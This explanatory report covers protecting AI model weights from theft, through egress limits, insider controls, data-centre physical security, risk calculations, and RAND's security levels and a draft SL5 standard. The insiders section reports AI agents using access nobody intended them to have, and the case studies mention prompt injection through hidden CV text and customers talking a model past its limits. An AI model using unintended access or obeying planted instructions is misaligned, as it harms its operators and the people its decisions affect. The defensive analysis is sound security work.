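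A thief can also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends blocking any message leaving the server that doesn't match an incoming request. The thief would then need an outside accomplice to send requests, and the service could check its customers' identities. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* suggests having a language model measure how probable each outgoing text is, because raw weights written as text would look like gibberish. A thief could hide the data in fluent sentences instead, but these have less room for hidden data, so the theft would take longer.

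Services that produce images or video need far more bandwidth than text services. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests placing the language model on separate servers with their own internal bandwidth limit, so that the large files leave from machines that do not hold its weights. The image model's weights would still be on servers with the looser limit that large files require.

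None of these measures stops someone from carrying out a drive. A device smaller than a phone can hold a terabyte, and copying that much at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. Operators can disable the ports on servers, search people as they leave and destroy old drives on the premises. They can also encrypt stored weights and release the key only to attested machines, so that a stolen drive is useless without the key.

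An egress cap gives little protection against distillation, because the weights never leave and the service meant to send the answers. Guo and Tomlinson therefore want the gateway to log queries with their answers and look for suspicious patterns.

### Insiders

Developers can start by counting every person and account that can read the weights, including contractors, cloud administrators and the accounts that programs use. Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents, which they regard as insiders because agents act on their own with the access their operators give them. Agents with broad credentials can copy files as easily as an engineer can, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that they will sometimes use access nobody intended them to have.

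The number of employees who can read the weights matters because a thief needs to succeed with only one of them. Suppose that in any year a thief has one chance in 1,000 of bribing, blackmailing or deceiving a given employee. If 1,000 employees can read the weights, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With 50 employees, it is about 5%. If reading the weights also requires two people acting together, the thief must succeed with at least two of the 50, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

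These figures assume that each attempt is independent, so they understate the risk. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask which colleagues are in debt and might therefore be easier to recruit. Two-person rules work better when the two people come from different teams and cannot choose each other.

Separation of duties extends the idea from single actions to whole jobs. An engineer who can read the weights should not also be able to raise the egress cap or delete the logs, because one person could then steal the weights and erase the evidence. Small companies find this difficult because the same few people often run everything.

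Vetting gives limited protection. A background check can find a false CV or an undisclosed employer, but it covers only the past, and someone may threaten or bribe an employee years later. Some staff will also object to repeated checks on their finances and contacts. Limits on access to the weights help even when vetting fails, and they also protect honest employees, because a thief gains less by threatening them.

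The most cautious designs keep almost all people and networks away from the model. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets out a plan for a site that could withstand a state attacker, with fixed software, no network connection, few staff on site and strict limits on what anyone brings in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions, so a public chat service could not work this way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similar site and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

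### Electromagnetic leakage

Electronic circuits give off faint radio signals as they work, and the power they draw varies with what they compute. Someone with a sensitive receiver near a building can sometimes infer part of the data being processed inside. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that data-centre standards rarely recommend protection against this outside classified sites, although protection matters more when the attacker is a capable state.

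At 100 bits a second, an attacker would need about 2,500 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but less than three seconds to copy a 256-bit encryption key. Shielding a whole data centre to protect the weights is therefore hard to justify at such rates, but it may be worth shielding the few machines that hold the encryption keys and placing them well away from the outer walls.

### Attacks on the building

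In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the structures and cut power, and that firefighting had caused water damage.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that should not all fail together. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported at the time that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. In Bahrain, one zone was damaged in March and a second failed in April. Amazon announced in September that it could not restore its Bahrain region, or any data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, according to the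 Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can attack several of them in the same war.

The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost fared better because it had already reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, its president told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Scientific American*, but only about one customer in 20 was affected. Stokel-Walker also reports that Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in October and damaged AI infrastructure.

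Protesters have attacked a site in Amsterdam where Pure Data Centres is building for Microsoft. In July 2026 they threw balloons of a corrosive mixture over the fence, but Pure Data Centres said the foundations were unharmed, according to 24 Канал's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*. In November a group broke in, climbed a crane and the roof, and damaged the building. Police arrested between 150 and 200 people, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026). Although an unfinished building holds no weights to steal, intruders could hide a device there, so the owner should inspect the site before servers arrive.

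Most industry standards focus on keeping intruders out and barely cover attacks from the air. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Operators can detect an approaching drone with radar and cameras, but the law usually forbids them to jam it or shoot it down. Reuters reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a large AI project.

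Storing copies of the weights in different places conflicts with the advice to keep few copies. A developer with a single copy could lose a model that took months to train, but each backup gives thieves another target. An encrypted backup in another region is a reasonable compromise if the developer stores the key elsewhere and requires two people to approve its use. The developer should also test restoring the model, because the backup is useless if the key was destroyed along with the original.

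## Working out how much protection a deployment needs

Most security measures, including backups, cost money or involve some other trade-off, and no deployment needs all of them. For example, radio shielding would be a waste of money for a shop that uses AI to answer questions about deliveries. A company can work out which measures its system needs in seven steps.

1. List the assets, from the weights to computing time, including any copies that a gateway vendor or a host holds.
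2. For each asset, write down what would happen if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable, and who would be hurt. Harm to customers and strangers counts as well as harm to the company.
3. Name the likely attackers and how capable they are. RAND's five classes, OC1 to OC5, are a convenient scale. Dishonest employees and the company's own AI agents also belong here.
4. Trace each attacker's routes to each asset through the layers, and note who controls each layer. A thief might get from a key in a public code repository to the gateway, and from there to the prompts.
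5. Choose controls (protective measures) for those routes, starting with the ones that block several routes at once. If the host controls the layer, the company has to get the control into the contract or find another host.
6. Judge the residual risk, which is what could still go wrong with the controls in place. A named manager should accept it in writing, pay for more protection or cancel the deployment.
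7. Set an expiry date for the assessment, and list the events that reopen it sooner, such as a new model, a new supplier, wider permissions or a breach at a similar company.

The third and fourth steps depend on judgment even in well-funded studies. To study how attackers might steal frontier models, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and asked how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Its scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Two engineers spending an afternoon on these steps will produce rougher estimates, but their list of routes is still useful because each route can help them identify a control, even if nobody can say how likely the attack is.

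### Rating harm as low, moderate or high

American federal agencies have had a standard method for the second step since 2004. It comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. An agency takes each type of information in a system and rates the harm from losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability:

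- Low means limited harm. The organisation can still do its main work, though noticeably less well.
- Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or significant harm to people that does not threaten their lives.
- High means severe or catastrophic harm. The organisation can no longer perform one of its main functions, loses a great deal of money, or puts lives at risk.

For each of the three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability), the system gets the highest rating of any information in it. One of NIST's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds sensor readings and routine office records. The readings need no secrecy, but wrong or missing ones could be disastrous, so they rate high for integrity and availability. The office records rate low for all three. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The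 managers in the example then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could also reveal how the system works.

Agencies then usually reduce the three ratings to a single level, again by taking the highest, and review it over the system's life, as the related control *RA-2 Security Categorization* describes. Taking the highest makes sense because an intruder who gets into a system can often reach everything in it. But one sensitive file can raise a large system's level to high, so companies have good reason to move such files to a separate, smaller system.

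A FIPS 199 rating is quick to produce because it leaves out how likely an attack is. Agencies therefore have to add information about threats and weaknesses afterwards. The table applies the method to three invented deployments.

| Deployment | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant on an open-weight model | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
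| Hiring tool on a rented cloud | Moderate | High | Low | High |
| Closed frontier model with strong cyber capability | High | High | Moderate | High |

### A shop assistant on an open-weight model

An online garden shop runs an AI assistant on a rented server. The assistant uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and it can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50.

The weights don't need to be kept secret. RAND leaves published models out of its recommendations because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. So the shop doesn't need egress caps or two-person approval for reading the weights. It still needs to guard against tampering, because an altered model or tokenizer could send customers to a fraudulent website or add hidden commands to the assistant's tool calls. The customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes card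 numbers. The credentials for the order database and the payment service are probably the most valuable data on the server.

The likely attackers are criminals who scan the internet for easy targets. They could come in through an exposed port on the inference server, a poisoned package or a leaked key. The shop can block most of these attacks cheaply. It should check the hashes of the model's files against the original developer's, close the server's ports to outsiders, give the assistant a database credential that can only read orders, and delete old chats. The payment service should enforce the $50 limit itself, because a customer may get the model to ignore a limit that exists only in the system prompt.

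If the assistant fails, staff can answer emails for a day. The remaining risk, which the owner might reasonably accept, is that the host's administrators could read the chats. The shop should reopen the assessment before letting the assistant change delivery addresses or issue larger refunds.

Open weights also let an attacker download the shop's model and practise jailbreaks on it without appearing in the shop's logs. LeftoverLocals, the attack on uncleared GPU memory, required a copy of the victim's model, which an attacker can download if the weights are open. But open weights let the shop run the model on its own machines, without sending prompts to anyone else, and change hosts without changing models. If the shop fine-tunes the model on customers' chats, it has to keep the new weights secret because they may reveal some of those chats.

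Publishing a model is also irreversible. If developers later discover that it has a dangerous ability, they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas they could still restrict access to a closed model. RAND therefore advises developers to decide before publishing a model whether its risks justify controlling access.

### A hiring tool on a rented cloud

A software company ranks job applicants for 200 employers with a model it fine-tuned and runs on a rented cloud. It stores two million CVs. A leak would expose addresses, work histories and some notes about illnesses. This harm would be significant but rarely life-threatening, so the confidentiality rating is moderate.

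Integrity rates high because a tool with corrupted rankings has lost its main function, and people may not notice for months. Rejected applicants don't see the scores, and employers don't find out how the people they turned away would have performed. Availability rates low because an employer can usually wait a few days for a shortlist.

The company has to consider criminals who want personal data, applicants who want a better rank, and employees who hold a grudge or have a friend looking for work. Every applicant can send the system a file, which could exploit the program that opens CVs, much as a dataset did at Hugging Face, or contain hidden text telling the model to rank it first. An employee or intruder could also change the scoring instructions in the database, as CodeWall could have done at McKinsey.

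The company should open CVs in virtual machines that hold no credentials for anything else. It should require a second person to approve changes to the scoring instructions. It can also score the same hundred test applications every morning and investigate if the results change, which would catch some silent tampering without anyone reading real CVs. If the company worries about the cloud provider's administrators, it can pay for confidential computing.

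Some hidden text will still get through. The company could show recruiters the plain text that the model received, and should not let the tool reject anyone by itself. European law also sets additional requirements for hiring systems.

### A closed frontier model with strong cyber capability

The third developer has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks, and sells access to it with safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals and use it to attack hospitals, banks or governments that had never dealt with the developer. Most of the harm would therefore fall on people other than the developer.

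The attackers include the most capable states, and they could get in through any layer, from the firmware to the staff. The developer needs to keep few copies of the weights, tightly cap outbound data, require independent approval for transfers, use attested machines and closely limit who can read checkpoints. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, group such controls by the class of attacker they are meant to withstand.

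The developer also has to do the assessment earlier than the other two companies, because protection must be in place before the training run produces its first checkpoint worth stealing. If the residual risk is too high, the developer can delay the run or keep the model on an isolated site, but neither option helps after a theft.

FIPS 199 gives this model and the hiring tool the same overall rating because its top category has no upper limit. Yet stealing the model could lead to attacks on thousands of organisations, whereas a theft of the hiring tool exposes CVs. A developer at this end of the scale needs a finer measure, and economists have proposed calculating one in dollars.

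### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, v the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and z the extra spending, which lowers that chance to S(z). The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending,

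S(z) × L + z.

It should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar spent on security helps less than the one before and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. In their model, the company faces one threat, decides once and can buy security in any amount. It is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. Their L includes the probability of an attack, and the example below assumes that an attack will happen.

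One formula that fits these assumptions is

S(z) = v / (az + 1),

where a measures how well the money works. Spending 1/a dollars halves the chance of a breach. The next dollar saves exactly one dollar when avL / (az + 1)² = 1, so the best spend is

z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a.

As an invented example, suppose a breach would cost the developer of the frontier model $50 million, v is 0.1, and a is 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. Then avL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best amount to spend is (7.07 − 1) / 0.00001, or about $607,000.

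The company should spend about 12% of the $5 million it would expect to lose without that spending. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of formulas, including this one, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the formula used here, it never exceeds 25%. The percentage stays low because early spending removes most of the risk and later spending removes little.

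### Harm to other people

The $50 million covers only the developer's own losses. Suppose thieves who stole the model would also do $5 billion (another invented number) of damage to others. L is then $5.05 billion, and the best amount to spend rises to about $7.0 million.

| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $50 million | $5.05 billion |
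| Best spend | $607,000 | $7.0 million |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Remaining expected loss to the developer | $707,000 | $70,000 |
| Remaining expected loss to others | $71 million | $7 million |

Going from the first budget to the second costs $6.4 million. It reduces the developer's own expected loss by about $640,000 and other people's by about $64 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will refuse, because the increase costs about ten times what it would expect to save.

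Economists call such harm an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities can make it rational for companies to invest less in security than would be best for society. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024) also finds underinvestment, in a model where customers cannot see how much a company spends on security. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by making companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on their customers.

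In the frontier case, a developer worth $1 billion cannot pay for $5 billion of damage, so liability would not give it a reason to prevent all of that damage. A minimum standard doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay, but a regulator has to know what to require.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because few people are risk-neutral about a disaster. The $7.0 million figure therefore shows which way the budget should move, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much to spend. A society that is especially averse to disasters would want the developer to spend more.

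The best amount to spend also depends heavily on the formula. Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas is S(z) = v^(az + 1). With the same invented numbers, the best amount is about $206,000 counting only the developer's own loss, and only $407,000 when harm to others is included. Each additional $100,000 divides the chance of a breach by ten, which is hard to believe when the attacker is a state. But no public data show which curve a frontier developer faces.

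The second formula also implies that some information is too exposed to be worth protecting. If a is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. RAND concentrates on weights instead of model architecture, the design into which the weights fit, for a similar reason. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and one of them could leave with it memorized.

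Real security measures also have to be bought whole. A data centre cannot buy a tenth of an isolated management network, for example. If the expected loss is $5 million and a single $4 million measure would remove nearly all of it, the measure is worth buying, even at 80% of the expected loss. The 37% bound does not hold in such cases.

A developer also needs to estimate the chance of a breach, which Gordon and Loeb admit nobody has a simple way to determine. This is hardest for rare disasters. If a $5 billion theft has one chance in 1,000 of happening each year, the expected loss is $5 million a year. At one chance in 10,000, it is $500,000. In either case, a company would most likely see no theft in 30 years (the probabilities are 97% and 99.7%), so it cannot determine from its own records which estimate to use.

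### Why an assessment needs a date

Even a good estimate of attackers' abilities goes out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released afterwards exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. AISI warns that its longest estimates rely on only six tasks.

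Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no planted route in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems.

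Two models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, as AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours reported in headlines was its fastest run.

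The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own defences. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services sooner than intended. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, which more money or human help could improve, but they might do worse against a company whose staff were watching.

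In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that AI progress changes the risk for every organisation. He advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports.

The price may affect small companies most. The garden shop could once assume that a skilled attacker would not spend days on it. If a break-in costs a few hundred dollars of computing, that assumption weakens, and the shop should plan for more capable attackers than the opportunists in its first assessment. For now, criminals would have to get past the safeguards on the public versions of these models or steal the weights.

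Open-weight models may soon remove that obstacle. AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks through most of 2025. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Such models would raise the risk for the shop and the hiring company. They would lower one part of the frontier developer's risk, because a thief gains less from stealing a model when anyone can download one with similar hacking skills. But the developer's next model would probably be more capable and would need its own assessment.

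A year therefore looks too long for an assessment of any internet-connected system to remain valid. Six months is a reasonable maximum at the current pace, and developers should reassess sooner if there is a major new model or a serious flaw in the serving software.

### Rules of thumb and fixed levels

Companies can do a lot without estimating any probabilities. The NCSC advises them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be online, fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack. Haigh acknowledges that none of this is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These measures help against nearly every attacker, so misjudging who the attackers are does little damage.

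Such rules can conflict. For example, fixing flaws within hours can conflict with Wiz's advice to wait a day before installing new packages. The rules also suit ordinary organisations best, and a frontier developer could follow all of them without limiting how fast its model weights can leave its network.

For such developers, fixed levels have a practical advantage over calculation. The developer or a regulator chooses a level based on the worst plausible harm and the attackers who would want to cause it, and each level comes with a list of controls that outsiders can check. RAND argues for this kind of shared understanding because one security team's unusual view of the risks can affect people far outside the company.

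A calculated budget is much easier to manipulate. In the example above, a developer who claimed that halving the chance of a breach costs $10 million, not $100,000, would calculate that the best amount to spend is zero, and few outsiders could prove the claim wrong.

Levels are crude by comparison, because two developers at the same level may face different dangers, and a company can have every control on the list and still run some of them badly. The seven steps are still needed to find routes that the list misses. Calculation is most useful for smaller choices above the required minimum, such as whether to spend $200,000 on extra monitoring or on stricter control of checkpoints. A wrong guess about the size of the loss affects both options equally, so the comparison can be sound even if both figures are wrong.

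## Security levels and what frontier developers have committed to

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 study of the theft of model weights. It pairs five levels of protection with five classes of attacker, so a developer that wants to keep out the third class should aim for the third level. By then, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had permanently leaked. RAND's examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

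The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a developer could meet one of its levels and still train on poisoned data or run a service that often fails.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and defines each by the largest operation it includes. The table uses the definitions as reprinted in RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

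| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
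| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Insiders belong to OC3 even though they usually have little money or hacking skill. A senior researcher may already have the access that outside hackers would spend months trying to get. RAND grouped insiders with these hackers because defending against either takes about the same investment, though some of the measures differ.

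Budgets per operation can make states look weaker than they are, because a state can use the same tool in many operations. If an agency pays $500,000 for a way to break into a popular browser and uses it in 50 operations, it costs $10,000 per operation. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

AI is also making skill cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs through AISI's test network cost $168 each, so an OC2 budget would pay for about 60 of them if the attacker could get past the model's safeguards. A developer that planned for OC2 in 2024 should probably now expect some attackers with OC2 budgets to have OC3 skills.

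### From 38 routes to five levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, wiretaps, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

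The experts then scored each route from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each class of attacker. RAND showed them the draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. It discarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had already done. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies. They knew the systems well, but their employers would have to pay for the measures RAND recommended.

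A score describes the chance that one operation using a given attack route succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The chance that at least one of many operations succeeds is higher.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. If the experts gave a route a 1 for OC1 and OC2 but a 3 for OC3, the defence against it belongs in SL3, because OC3 is the lowest class with a score above 1. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

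This rule makes the scale less arbitrary than a committee's list of good practices, but RAND also adjusted the levels after discussions with the experts, partly because defences depend on one another.

The scores are most reliable for the least capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, especially about whether states could steal data through stray signals or had large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

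### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the main additions.

| Level | Should usually stop | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor login, limited permissions, regular updates, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
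| SL3 | OC3 | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, break-in tests by an elite outside team | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, no personal devices near the weights, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical proofs that key hardware works as designed, protection equal to that for top-secret information | 8 |

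A company gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a large cloud provider. SL2 mostly requires well-known good practices, but the company has to apply them everywhere. The breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

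At SL3 the developer must assume that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through an employee's account. Only a few people can therefore reach the weights, and they must go through a small program that answers their requests without giving them the file. SL4 moves the most important protections from software into hardware, because states are likely to know of software flaws that nobody else has found. In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

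The independent layers matter because any one of them may fail. If each layer stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 gets through four, and one in 100 million gets through eight. Real layers are rarely that independent. A single administrator's account may control several of them. A developer should therefore check what its layers have in common before counting them.

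Extra spending on defending one route of attack does not protect the others. A developer with excellent protection against hackers could still lose its model weights through a forgotten backup or a bribed technician. RAND therefore recommends getting one security level working well before moving to the next. However, a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest parts of the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

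RAND's experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 were far apart. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting a few dozen at most and others considering such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

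Experts also disagreed about limits on outbound data, which some called extremely useful and cheap and others called ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculations in the section on data centres support the first view for text services and the second for services that send out images or video.

RAND presents the levels as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance test. Companies that claim to "meet SL3" can therefore mean different things unless someone writes down precisely what each level requires.

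### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has begun to specify what the top level, SL5, requires. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in March 2026 as version 0.1, contains 43 controls in 10 families. The draft reprints selected controls from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use, and adds what an AI developer would have to do differently. It concentrates on controls that take years to put in place and leaves out many others that SL5 also needs.

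The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would earn less of its money from selling answers to customers and more from using its models internally, so it could cut those models off from the internet. All training, research and internal use would take place on a network with no outside connections. The buildings would have shielding against radio leakage, double sets of interlocking doors and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

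Inside this network, the weights would be kept in still more restricted areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave.

These rules would slow research. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings usually writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries again. The draft bans this approach inside the enclaves, where each new program would first have to pass testing and signing. The Task Force proposes keeping as much research as possible outside the enclaves, where AI systems could write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of every program. This would help with work that does not need direct access to the weights, but research on the internal workings of the most capable models, including some meant to make them safer, would still be slow.

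#### Accelerators

The draft requires accelerators that protect their own memory even when an intruder controls the rest of the server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement, because they rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. NVIDIA's security claims for the chips also exclude physical attacks.

Even if chips run only signed code, an intruder who can choose the order of approved programs could combine individually harmless ones to send out weights. For example, one program might copy a block of memory, and another might send a block of results to the server. Chips could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences of programs. Alternatively, a developer could combine many small operations into larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, even in combination. The second method does not depend on the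 chip maker but may be harder for the developer to implement.

The Task Force does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chip makers need years to add security features, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the design.

#### Distributed training

Each weight enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Larger transfers would have to use encrypted drives. These rules are much stricter than treating several data centres and the fibre between them as one protected area.

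The rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Accelerators normally exchange their updates at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, a daily delivery of drives would leave 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model at different sites would diverge. The draft mentions daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Developers could avoid the problem by building a single site large enough for the whole run, but they would need to find enough power in one place.

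The Task Force says it would reconsider if someone showed that long-distance connections can withstand attacks by the most capable states. For less sensitive traffic between buildings, it already accepts two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

#### People and incoming data

Private companies cannot run the same background checks as governments. The draft proposes five grades of staff, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher grade, and requires two people of the highest grade to be present in the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether these measures are enough without government help. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring.

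An isolated network still needs training data from outside, and some of that data may contain hidden attacks on the model. The draft requires developers to hold incoming data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, with people reviewing suspicious items. But according to the draft, existing tools cannot reliably detect attacks by sophisticated opponents. This is a more serious gap than the missing chip features, because nobody knows whether research will close it.

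### Whether SL5 can arrive in time

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so models that need SL5 protection could exist before it is available. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present course, automated research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

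*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, states that developers can already build SL5 sites with proven technology. RAND's design separates the system into strictly isolated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. But these sites run finished models on fixed software. They do not secure training or research, and a thief could take the weights from the training cluster instead. A developer would therefore gain little from moving a finished model to such a site if a copy remained somewhere less secure.

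Developers can best answer the objection about time by starting early on whatever takes longest. The Task Force hopes that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but this will work only if the shielded buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff already exist. Radio shielding, for example, is far easier to install in a new building than to add around thousands of running accelerators.

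An early start also costs money, and a developer might never need SL5, so the cheapest preparations are the most attractive at first. A developer can ask chip makers for security features, choose a site with room for fences and controlled zones, and begin vetting staff, all without isolating its research network. In an essay for the think tank IFP, some of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 study propose a national sprint towards SL5 with help from the American government. That help would be most useful for background checks, which require powers that companies cannot buy.

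### Protecting research methods

A rival who cannot steal a model may still steal the knowledge needed to build one. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to cover "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper.

These methods can be very valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needed $300 million of computing would need only about $106 million a year later. A rival who stole a year's worth of methods could make the same saving at once. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers to train a model, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights only has to run them. But the stolen methods can also improve the rival's later models.

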